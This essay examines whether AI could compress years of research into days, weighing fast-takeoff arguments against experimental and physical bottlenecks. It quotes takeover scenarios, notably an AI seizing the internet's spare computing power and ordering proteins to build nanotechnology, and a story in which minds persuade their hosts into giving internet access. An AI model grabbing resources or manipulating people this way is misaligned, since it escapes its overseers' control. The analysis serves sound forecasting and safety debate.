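# Can scientific and engineering progress happen in days or hours? The arguments and the historical record

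## What would it mean for progress to happen in days or hours?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that once a machine can do research about as well as a skilled human, work that now takes years or decades will take days or hours. Others think this is impossible, because research depends on experiments, prototypes and construction, which take time however fast anyone thinks. It matters who is right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a sharp acceleration would leave no time to deliberate at length about new laws and institutions or to improve them through slow trial and error.

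The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a concrete scenario, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes in *Thinkism* in order to attack it. In this scenario, an AI smarter than any human absorbs all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, so it can predict what shape a newly designed chain of amino acids will take. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make such chains for customers, and a courier delivers the proteins two days later. When mixed together, the proteins assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound and can build more advanced devices.

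The whole sequence takes about three days, most of it spent on delivery. This assumes that no batch comes back misfolded and that the AI never has to order twice. The sequence also depends heavily on its last step, molecular nanotechnology, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the institute, described as the ability to make arbitrary objects to atomic-level specifications. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2001) also cited theoretical designs by the engineer Eric Drexler for manufacturing systems that copy themselves in less than an hour. Anyone with such a machine could skip the years it takes to build factories.

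Kelly finds the assumption behind the scenario in the essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, which says that even humans could probably overcome the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. On this view, solving a technical problem only takes enough thought, so a fast enough thinker can solve it early. Calendar time is time as measured by an outside clock, while subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind does, stated as the time a human would need to do it. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that superintelligent machines could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than humans on existing hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, a year of human thought takes about 53 minutes of calendar time, and the two-day wait for the courier lasts about 55 years of subjective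 time. Much of the dispute is about what a mind could achieve in those 55 years, before the parcel arrives.

### From Good's machine to the fast takeoff

The underlying argument is older than the institute. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than any human could. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He gave no duration in that passage, so an explosion in his sense could take a weekend or a century. He also started from a machine already far above human ability, whereas later writers mostly ask how long it would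 take to get there from human level.

By 2001 Yudkowsky had defined a "hard takeoff" as a mind's passage from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". He added that AIs of roughly human ability would then exist very briefly, if at all. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days.

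Bostrom's reasoning rests on a simple ratio, which Katja Grace's reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* (2014) sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom expects effort to rise once machines reach human level, first because people invest more and later because the AI contributes. After a point he calls "crossover", the system's own work produces most of the improvement. Grace uses Google to illustrate how far off crossover can be. If Google makes its search 10 percent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

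Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one. Grace reconstructs the argument in ten steps and says she does not think it holds. Its conclusion is "within minutes to years", a range so wide that even a reader who accepts every step has no particular reason yet to expect days.

The case for the short end of that span relies on the possibility that recalcitrance is very low. A project might suddenly buy far more hardware, let its AI read everything humans have written, or find the one insight it lacked. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that these suggestions assume rapid progress without explaining it. Developers with a promising system would already be running it on nearly the best hardware they could get, and how fast a machine reads doesn't show how fast anyone can design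 its successor.

"Fast" can describe a takeoff much longer than Bostrom's minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year (quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, 2020). A takeoff that fails this test counts as fast but could still last for years.

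In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". MIRI published the posts as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself and plans to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed such a programme for computers in 1962. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it never became radically more productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.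 Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to count, because so little of what the team produced made it more productive. In his post *Hard Takeoff*, he predicted a discontinuity at the point where an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do. The two also debated live in 2011. They argued mostly about the strength of the feedback loop and whether a single project could outrun the rest of the world. Kelly's objection that slower physical processes would hold everything up is a separate one.

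### Three claims under one name

"Progress in days" can mean any of the following, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

- An AI's own software improves within days. The clock starts at human-level AI and stops at AI far beyond it. All the work happens on computers, though it may include long training runs.
- Someone makes a scientific discovery within days. The clock starts when a researcher, human or machine, takes up the question, and stops when the answer has survived a test.
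- Someone builds a new physical technology and puts it to use within days. Here the clock runs on until the thing does its job outside the laboratory.

Yudkowsky's hard takeoff belongs under software. The courier scenario is mostly about the other two, since its AI is already smarter than any human at the start and then grows by seizing hardware. One can accept rapid progress in software without accepting it in technology, though people infer the second from the first by supposing that such a capable mind would find the rest easy. Kelly comes close to this position when he imagines that the world recognises a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, asks what happens the next day, and answers "not much". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* rejects the fast takeoff in software as well, but adds that even a superintelligence that appeared quickly would have to develop new technologies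 at the pace of real-world tests. Conversely, a quick discovery need not involve a self-improving AI.

### Five stages, five clocks

A research project can be divided into five parts, which are accumulated knowledge, an idea, a test, construction and use. Different factors set the pace of each part, and the courier scenario treats the parts very unevenly.

| Stage | What it consists of | What sets its pace | In the courier scenario |
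|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated knowledge | Data, methods and instruments from earlier work | The whole history of the field | Already there, at no cost in time |
| Idea | A hypothesis or a design | Speed of thought and computation | A few hours |
| Test | An experiment or prototype that can fail | The process under study, and the number of attempts | No separate step |
| Construction | Making the thing in the quantity needed | Materials, machines, factories | Two days, including delivery |
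| Use | Putting the thing to work | Training, permits, supply, willingness to adopt | No separate step |

Protein folding shows why the first row belongs in the table. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that anyone with a computer can now estimate the shape of a natural protein, an advance that won a Nobel Prize in 2024. A computer can therefore already do something like the work that the scenario fits into a "few more hours", although the tools still struggle with proteins that sit inside membranes and with some that change shape. But the same review notes that the tools depended on decades of laborious experiments to determine the shapes of actual proteins. One can reasonably say that AI estimates a protein's shape in hours or in decades, depending on whether one counts those experiments.

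Comments on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* debated how long construction and use would take. One reader raised Yudkowsky's own version of the courier story, in which the AI emails a DNA sequence and has molecular nanotechnology a few days after the proteins arrive. The essay's author replied that only small amounts of protein would arrive by mail. An AI that wanted more would need laboratories, which take time to build and equip, and probably lawyers to obtain the permits. The response was that self-replicating machines could double about every 100 seconds and would need no lawyers. Two hours at that rate is 72 doublings, so a speck of material would be enough to start with. But this removes the need for factories only if the first replicator works, and the scenario leaves out the testing needed to find out whether it does.

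### The argument against days

Together, Kelly's essay and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* give a fairly complete argument that can be set out in four premises. Its conclusion is that no discovery that depends on experiment, and no new physical technology, will go from idea to use within days, even if an AI far more capable than any human does the thinking.

1. *Research needs feedback from the world.* Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His example is ageing: no mind could work out how a cell ages by reading all the existing literature and contemplating it, because the necessary data are not there yet. Mathematics falls outside the premise, since a proof needs no laboratory. AI software falls inside it, if feedback includes training a system and seeing how it performs. A run of substantial discoveries or working devices that researchers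 derived from existing data alone, and that proved right at the first attempt, would refute the premise. A single lucky guess would not.

2. *That feedback takes calendar time.* Experiments on living things, Kelly writes, take years, months or at the least days, and nobody can hurry the metabolism of the cell under study. The total wait is roughly the length of one round of experiment multiplied by the number of rounds that have to follow one another. A critic can therefore attack either factor. It would be enough to show that the decisive experiments in a field finish within minutes or hours and that few rounds are necessary, or that researchers could run side by side most of what they now run in sequence.

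3. *Neither faster minds nor simulation removes most of the delay.* *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* allows that a human-level mind running on a computer much faster than real time might change matters to some degree, but points out that Bostrom expects machine intelligence to arrive before anyone can copy a brain into software. It also holds that computers cannot feasibly simulate most of the relevant systems, perhaps ever. Kelly adds that people must check a simulation against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* takes the opposite view: physical tests would cost a superintelligence some time, but probably not enough to hinder it much. So both sides accept some delay and disagree about the amount. Projects in which simulation, or a much better choice of experiments, eliminated most of the waiting would refute the premise as it stands. The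 conclusion could survive even that. Cutting a ten-year project to one year removes 90 percent of the delay, and cutting it to ten days means removing about 99.7 percent.

4. *No past breakthrough ran the whole course in days.* *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* finds nothing in history that resembles a fast takeoff. The natural reply is that every past researcher was human. The essay answers that the first superintelligence does not exist yet, so whoever develops it must start with human levels of ability. That answer covers the road to superintelligence and leaves open what a superintelligence might invent afterwards. One well-documented breakthrough that went from idea to use within days would refute the premise, provided that the judges had agreed beforehand where the clock starts and stops. They would also have to agree on what counts as a breakthrough. One commenter on the essay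 warns that the verdict depends heavily on the choice of comparison, since AI systems with a single narrow skill have sometimes gone from below human level to above it quite quickly, and another quotes Christiano's view that nuclear weapons are probably the best counterexample to gradual progress.

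## If thinking became a thousand times faster, what would still take time?

In *Thinkism* (September 2008), Kelly claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Thinking harder about existing observations can produce new hypotheses and rule out those that conflict with the observations, but when two hypotheses fit equally well, someone has to take a new measurement. Kelly also says that no AI could get nuclear fusion working within a day by contemplating every past fission experiment.

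The next step in the argument is that the missing data arrive slowly. A collider takes years to build, and although extra builders can speed up construction, they can't speed up a cell's metabolism. When Kelly restated the argument in 2017, he still held that researchers must check a simulation against the real thing. He added that a model can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and that experiments tend to give contradictory results, which call for more experiments. If each experiment takes two weeks, 26 in a row take a year.

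Kelly expects AI to speed up research significantly, but he never says by how much. "Significant" could mean twice as fast or fifty times as fast. At fifty times, a ten-year project would take about ten weeks.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does offer a number. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what would hold such an AI back. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he lists five things that could be in short supply in the same way:

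- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells, animals, hardware and people all take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *The need for data.* Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can tell apart.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
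- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's habits slow things down, and an AI that respects people can't simply ignore them.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei thinks that most of these limits loosen with time. An AI might, for instance, find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. He guesses that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Although 1,000 years in ten and 100 years in one are both a hundredfold speed-up, some delays don't shrink in proportion. If a cancer treatment needs four consecutive six-month rounds of testing, those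 two years fit within a ten-year programme but not a one-year programme, however many other treatments researchers are testing at the same time.

The estimate rests mostly on Amodei's belief that biology is short of ideas. He thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in the field, and that a small number of people make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Some of that time went on laboratory work to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria, so faster thinking couldn't have saved all of it. But some delays that seem to come from waiting for data may come from a lack of ideas.

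### The arithmetic of waiting

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of problem. Amdahl's law, from 1967, gives the speed-up of a whole task when only part of it gets faster. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) states it, with different letters, as:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets.

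In a 300-day project where researchers spend 180 days thinking and 120 waiting for experiments, p is 0.6. If they think 1,000 times faster, the thinking takes a little over four hours, but the waiting still takes 120 days, so the whole project is only 2.5 times faster. Thinking a million times faster would save only about another four hours. To finish in one day while thinking 1,000 times faster, they would have to cut the waiting to about 20 hours, making it about 146 times shorter. Even if thinking were instant, the waiting would have to be 120 times shorter.

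The formula describes one project with a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models work that people share with AI agents, compares it with Gustafson's law (1988), under which extra processors may not finish a fixed problem much sooner but can handle more problems in the same time. A team that thinks 1,000 times faster could do the thinking for over 600 such projects in the 120 days it spends waiting for one. If enough laboratories were available, hundreds of results would arrive within several months, but none in the first week.

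Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, give numbers for a similar model in biomedicine. They imagine a three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are biological waiting that nothing can shorten, such as the time cells take to grow. They assume that a future AI makes mental work 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, based on the higher speed-ups in published work. If only the mental work gets faster, the project falls from 36 months to 12.2. If the laboratory work gets faster too, the project falls to 3.6 months, and biological waiting makes up 83 percent of it, compared with 8 percent of the original project.

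Even 3.6 months may be optimistic. The model treats ethics approval and peer review as mental work and makes them 100 times faster, although they consist largely of waiting for people to get round to them. In one study the team cites, peer review took 17 weeks, yet reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. The team also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, and seven thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for carrying out the experiments. One pointed out that the experiment was designed to look at effects three months after a treatment. But eight people is a very small sample, and they may have been picturing the tools they already knew.

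### Ways to wait less

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the arithmetic. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to their book, they compare faster thinking to a faster ride to the shops. The trip takes two hours of travel on horseback and one hour of choosing groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the total from three hours to 72 minutes, also a 2.5-fold speed-up.

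What they reject is the idea that the waiting has to stay the same. For a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human, 120 days is nearly 330 years of subjective time, and it could spend those years looking for ways to wait less. They list six:

- Get more out of old data, so that the test becomes unnecessary.
- Find a different test that is about as reliable but faster.
- Run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel and combine the results.
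- Test many things in a single experiment, and do the extra thinking it takes to untangle the results.
- Build a new instrument. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, an AI might order a single bacterium that makes them all.
- Skip the test, and build something that works whichever of the ten best guesses turns out to be right.

They see a little evidence for this in how people treat space probes. Software is easy to change, so programmers constantly try things out. A probe is very expensive, so engineers work hard to get it right before launch and pack in as many experiments as they can. But the probe still takes years to build and fly, so this reduces the number of launches more than the time needed.

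Better thinking could save time by choosing experiments that rule out more hypotheses. Suppose a billion hypotheses are equally likely. A researcher who eliminates a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each experiment needs about 72 experiments in a row to find the right one, while a researcher who eliminates half each time needs 30. If each experiment takes three days, the better researcher waits three months instead of seven. If each experiment had a thousand distinguishable outcomes, three experiments might be enough, which would take nine days. The time required therefore depends heavily on whether a field has instruments that can measure many things at once, and someone has to build those instruments first.

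*Think Twice* (2013), an essay replying to Kelly, describes a robotic system that runs 1,536 chemical tests at once with 23 nanolitres of each compound, and imagines warehouses full of such machines. But running tests in parallel doesn't make each one faster. If cells take three days to respond to a drug, testing 1,536 drugs at once still takes three days. The essay suggests that artificial chemical networks could imitate a cell's processes at higher speed, but concedes that researchers would still need physical experiments to verify their models.

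### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, the effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, as an example of people working on their own bottlenecks. By their account, its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers did most of the mapping in the final two years, using better methods and equipment.

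The project therefore saved two years of a planned 15, or 13 percent. The planners may already have counted on better machines, so improved methods probably saved more than this. Even so, the project took 13 years, and people had to develop the methods that made the end so quick. Nobody could have worked out the sequence from what biologists already knew, so machines had to read it from real DNA. The case supports the suggestion about new instruments, but not the one about skipping the test. Later projects do benefit from the improved methods. Amodei notes that the cost of reading and making DNA sequences has fallen by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades.

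### General relativity and the 1919 eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger case is general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. They say the theory wasn't tested on new data for eight years, until astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the total eclipse of May 1919. They argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

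The eight years must be counted from 1911, when Einstein predicted that a ray of starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 0.875 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) recounts that he doubled the figure in November 1915, once he had the full theory of general relativity. The eclipse came three and a half years later.

Anyone willing to accept Mercury's orbit as evidence could have saved all of that time. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain. On 18 November 1915, Einstein showed that his theory accounts for the difference. Nobody needed a new observation, because the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had discovered the anomaly more than half a century earlier, as *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) notes.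 The same data could also show that a theory was wrong. Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn describe in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021) how Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had done the calculation in 1913 for an earlier version of the theory, which gave only 18 arcseconds.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that scientists didn't count general relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit as a success, because the data came before the theory. That is too strong as a generalization. The mathematician David Hilbert wrote to Einstein the day after he presented the result to congratulate him on "conquering the perihelion motion".

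Of their historical examples, general relativity comes closest to progress in days. Einstein took about four years to get from his 1911 prediction to the finished theory, and most of that was thinking and mathematics. At 1,000 times the speed, it would have taken about a day and a half. He could have checked the result against Mercury's orbit at once, but only because astronomers had already spent many years measuring the planet's position.

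Getting new data was much slower. *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) records that observatories re-examined old eclipse photographs and organised expeditions to the eclipses of 1912, 1914 and 1918. In 1912 the astronomer Charles Perrine travelled to Brazil, but heavy rain prevented a measurement, according to *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019). The two expeditions that went to Crimea for the August 1914 eclipse failed completely. The weather was perfect that day in northern Norway, where another well-equipped expedition had gone, according to *Einstein and the Solar Eclipses* (2026). If Erwin Freundlich, the Berlin astronomer who led one of the Crimean teams, had gone there instead, he might have measured the bending of starlight almost five years before anyone else did, and the result would have been about twice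 what Einstein was then predicting.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest faster tests of general relativity, such as building telescopes to observe the effects of black holes. They add that a civilisation with spaceflight could compare clocks on satellites in less than a day. That is true once the satellites exist, but the first one reached orbit 42 years after Einstein finished the theory. A faster-thinking civilisation might have launched one much sooner, but it would still have had to build the rockets.

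They also say that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, so engineers could prepare for both answers without first settling which was right. This is sensible for one yes-or-no question. Ten independent yes-or-no questions would need 1,024 versions of the design, and none would help if the truth was something the designers hadn't thought of.

### How much can a mind infer from very little data?

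Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes the use of old data much further. A civilisation of people much smarter than us receives a series of coded pictures from another universe, one every ten years. It works out much of that universe's physics from the pictures and eventually persuades the senders to give it access to their internet. It then reads their physics papers and has their laboratories make proteins that assemble into tiny machines. All this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the civilisation. This is the courier scenario told from the AI's side, with a speed advantage of about 60 billion, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares claim only 10,000 for existing hardware.

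A story can't be evidence that such feats are possible, but Yudkowsky uses it to argue that people come nowhere near to using their data fully. Each bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. At that maximum rate, 20 bits could single out one hypothesis in a million, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple.

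But bits only help if they bear on the question. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal points out that a 400-megapixel photograph of a dark room, taken with the lens cap on, shows hardly more than one from a toy camera. A webcam also can't detect the gravity between two apples. Half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each of them billions of times harder. The frames show two apples falling side by side and not towards each other, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. To measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal illustrates the argument with pictures of an apple and of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither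 Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

Yudkowsky's sentence can be read as a weaker claim, since he says only that the AI would consider general relativity, perhaps without preferring it to Newton's theory. That may well be true, but an AI with the right theory somewhere on a long list doesn't yet know which one to build on.

The story is even consistent with Kelly's point about missing data. The civilisation's best minds spend ten years on the first picture and end up with two rival theories. The second picture favours one of them almost immediately, and the third forces a major revision. The inventions at the end also depend on the senders' physics papers, which report experiments the senders had already done.

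### How far can the delay shrink?

So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the waiting can shrink, and with Mercury the wait for new data could have disappeared. It is less clear that the waiting can usually shrink to days. The 300-day project would need a 146-fold cut, and the speed-ups that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected from laboratories are mostly much smaller or measure something else. One automated system for protein engineering took 6 months to do a project that would normally take 6 to 12, including shipping delays. Its developers thought that running it continuously might, at best, cut this to one or two weeks. An automated chemistry workflow did 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times the manual rate, but the gain came mainly from running samples in parallel and without breaks.

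Suppose that a quarter of the 120 days of waiting is for biological processes that nobody can speed up, the same proportion as in Hebenstreit and colleagues' model, and the rest becomes 25 times faster. With thinking 1,000 times faster as well, the project takes about 34 days instead of 300. That would be an enormous change for science, but 30 of the 34 days are biological waiting. To finish in a day, the researchers would need either existing data that already contain the answer or different experiments that could all finish within hours.

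## Could minds run on computers do years of research in a day?

A human brain can't think 1,000 times faster than it does, because its cells need time to fire and recover. A computer program runs as fast as its hardware allows. If a program could do what a researcher's brain does, it might get through years of thinking in a day.

The most literal way to obtain such a program is whole brain emulation, copying a particular brain into software closely enough that the program behaves as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work. Researchers would first record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After the subject dies, they would preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices with electron microscopes, so that software can trace which neurons connect to which. They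 would then build a model with the same wiring, tune it until its activity matches the recordings, and connect it to a real or virtual body.

The program has to produce the brain's behavior in the same way the brain does. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate that person's style very well, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

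The computing needed to simulate a brain depends on the level of detail. The simplest common model treats a neuron as a leaky store of charge that fires when the charge reaches a threshold, and needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. A model that tracks how sodium and potassium flow through the cell's membrane can need more than a thousand. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million operations per second for each neuron. If human neurons need the same number, simulating all 86 billion would take roughly 26 to 344 quadrillion operations per second to run at the speed of a living brain, and a thousand times as many to run 1,000 times faster.

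Adding more chips can speed up a simulated mind only up to a point, because neurons on different chips have to exchange signals. At 1,000 times human speed, a simulated millisecond lasts one microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres. At a million times human speed, light travels only 30 centimetres in a simulated millisecond. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds, so some chips could be farther apart than that, but a warehouse-sized computer probably couldn't run one mind at a million times human speed.

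An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would go through 2.7 subjective years in a day and 250 during a three-month experiment. Its operators could spare it that wait by saving it and restarting it when the results came in.

An emulation that works with physical equipment would often do better to run at about human speed during experiments and faster during planning and analysis. Suppose it runs at 1,000 times human speed while controlling a robot arm that takes two seconds to move a sample. Each movement would feel like 33 minutes to the emulation, which would use about 1,000 times as much computing per hour as it would at human speed.

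### How fast do simulated brains run today?

Nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of any animal's whole brain. Researchers have run very large brain simulations, but the largest all run slower than real time. The last column of the table gives the simulation speed ratio, the number of seconds of brain activity computed per second of calendar time. A ratio above 1 would mean the simulation ran faster than real time.

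| Simulation | Size | Model of each neuron | Times slower than life | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | Nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | Many connected compartments | About 32 | 0.03 |
| Human brain | 86 billion neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | A single point | 65 to 119 | 0.008 to 0.015 |
| Human cerebellum | 68 billion neurons, 5.4 trillion synapses | A single point | 578 | 0.002 |

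The mouse simulation ran on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo built the simulation with the Allen Institute in Seattle and reports that it covers 86 connected brain regions. It tracks ion flows and voltages within the branches of each neuron, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025) reports that one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

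Both human-scale figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues. Lu and colleagues' whole-brain simulation used 14,012 graphics processors and would produce at most 22 minutes of brain activity in a full day. To reach 1,000 times human speed, it would have to run at least 65,000 times faster, which is 16 doublings.

Even that probably understates the gap. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron in the cortex an average of 1,000 incoming connections, while real mammalian neurons form 8,000 to 30,000. The team also had no wiring diagram to copy, so they estimated the connections from brain scans divided into three-millimetre cubes. The resulting network is about the size of a human brain but can't do what a human brain does.

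Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the mouse project, told GeekWire something similar. He thinks that simulations on the scale of a monkey brain are now technically feasible, but that making them realistic would take much more experimental data and model building.

Researchers have imaged very little of the human brain finely enough to see individual synapses. The largest piece is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains around 16,000 cells, and when the data came out, people had fully checked the computer's tracing of only 104. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging an entire human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

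A complete wiring diagram wouldn't be enough to explain how the brain works, either. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, researchers activated individual neurons and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside the synapses. Results in the fruit fly are more encouraging. A simple model of over 127,000 neurons, based on the fly's wiring, got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right. Those predictions were mainly about feeding and grooming, which are much simpler than research.

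Language models already do some intellectual work quickly without copying a brain. A model that writes 50 words per second, a plausible speed for a commercial service, is 75 times faster than a person who types 40 words per minute. The gap in reading can be larger. A person who reads 250 words per minute needs almost seven hours to read a 100,000-word book, so a model that processes it in a minute is 400 times faster. The writing speedup is within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times, and both speedups are far below Yudkowsky and Soares's 10,000.

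But words per second are a poor measure of thinking. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning about something an expert sees at a glance, and when it runs a program to check its work, it has to wait for the program to finish, as a person would.

### Hanson's years and Shulman's days

Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* and Carl Shulman's guest post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, both from 22 November 2008, consider what would happen once an emulation worked. Both are part of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and both assume that running an emulation will at some point cost less than hiring a skilled person.

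Hanson expects dozens of groups to race to build the first emulation once a project with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, and he expects most of them to fail within a decade. When one group finally produces a sane and cooperative emulation, he doubts that its closest rival will be much more than a year behind, because he can't imagine many different approaches and he expects information to leak. The leader will then work on making its emulation cheaper. Hanson expects the first few orders of magnitude of cost reductions to come easily and later progress to depend on many small improvements.

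In Hanson's scenario, projects then start selling emulations, but regulators and customers may take months or years to accept them. Fast emulations eventually work on improving chips and emulations, and the whole economy settles into a faster rate of growth. Within a few years, growth might speed up again or reach its limits. Hanson therefore expects an enormous acceleration, but he expects it to take years and involve many competing groups.

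Shulman asks why the leading project would be in a hurry to sell. If an emulated engineer is cheaper than a hired one, the project can use its computers to run more engineers and have them improve the emulation software. He sets this out with three quantities:

- *s* is the number of researcher-years that have gone into the design so far.
- *h* is the amount of hardware the project has.
- *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as *s* rises.

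The stock of work then grows at this rate:

growth of s per year = h × e

With ten times the hardware, every stage takes a tenth of the time. Whether later stages go faster or slower than earlier ones depends on *e*. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, both double at regular intervals. If *e* rises more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises faster, each takes less time.

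A made-up example shows why Shulman expects the change to be sudden. If 5,000 people worked for ten years to build the first cheap emulation, they would do 50,000 researcher-years of work. Ten million copies running at human speed would do that much work in less than two days. Shulman thinks a government could run "many millions of copies" at once by devoting a large share of the country's server farms to them.

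Shulman's post gives no timetable, but his comments on Hanson's post do. He imagines emulations setting up new infrastructure "after a period of days", using automated nanotechnology factories that double in less than a week. Like the replicators in the courier scenario, these factories help only if the first one works. He also describes a mind that studies for a hundred subjective years in eight hours, then splits into a million copies, each running 1,000 times faster than a human. He asks Hanson whether those copies could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. The eight hours of study would require running at about 110,000 times human speed.

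The main disagreement is about whether one project could use its lead to get further ahead. Hanson argues that a project gives up rental income for every hour its own emulations spend on research, so the leader has a source of wealth but no special advantage in research, and anyone else with money can invest in research too. James Miller, another guest contributor, adds that a rival with good long-term prospects could raise all the money it needed from investors. Shulman replies that as long as only one project knows the cheap design, its money buys much more research than anyone else's. This seems right. If the secret lasts a year, as Hanson's own estimate of the lead might allow, Shulman's ten million copies would have plenty of time to extend the lead. If the design leaks within a week, or the project can only afford a few thousand copies, Hanson's scenario looks more likely.

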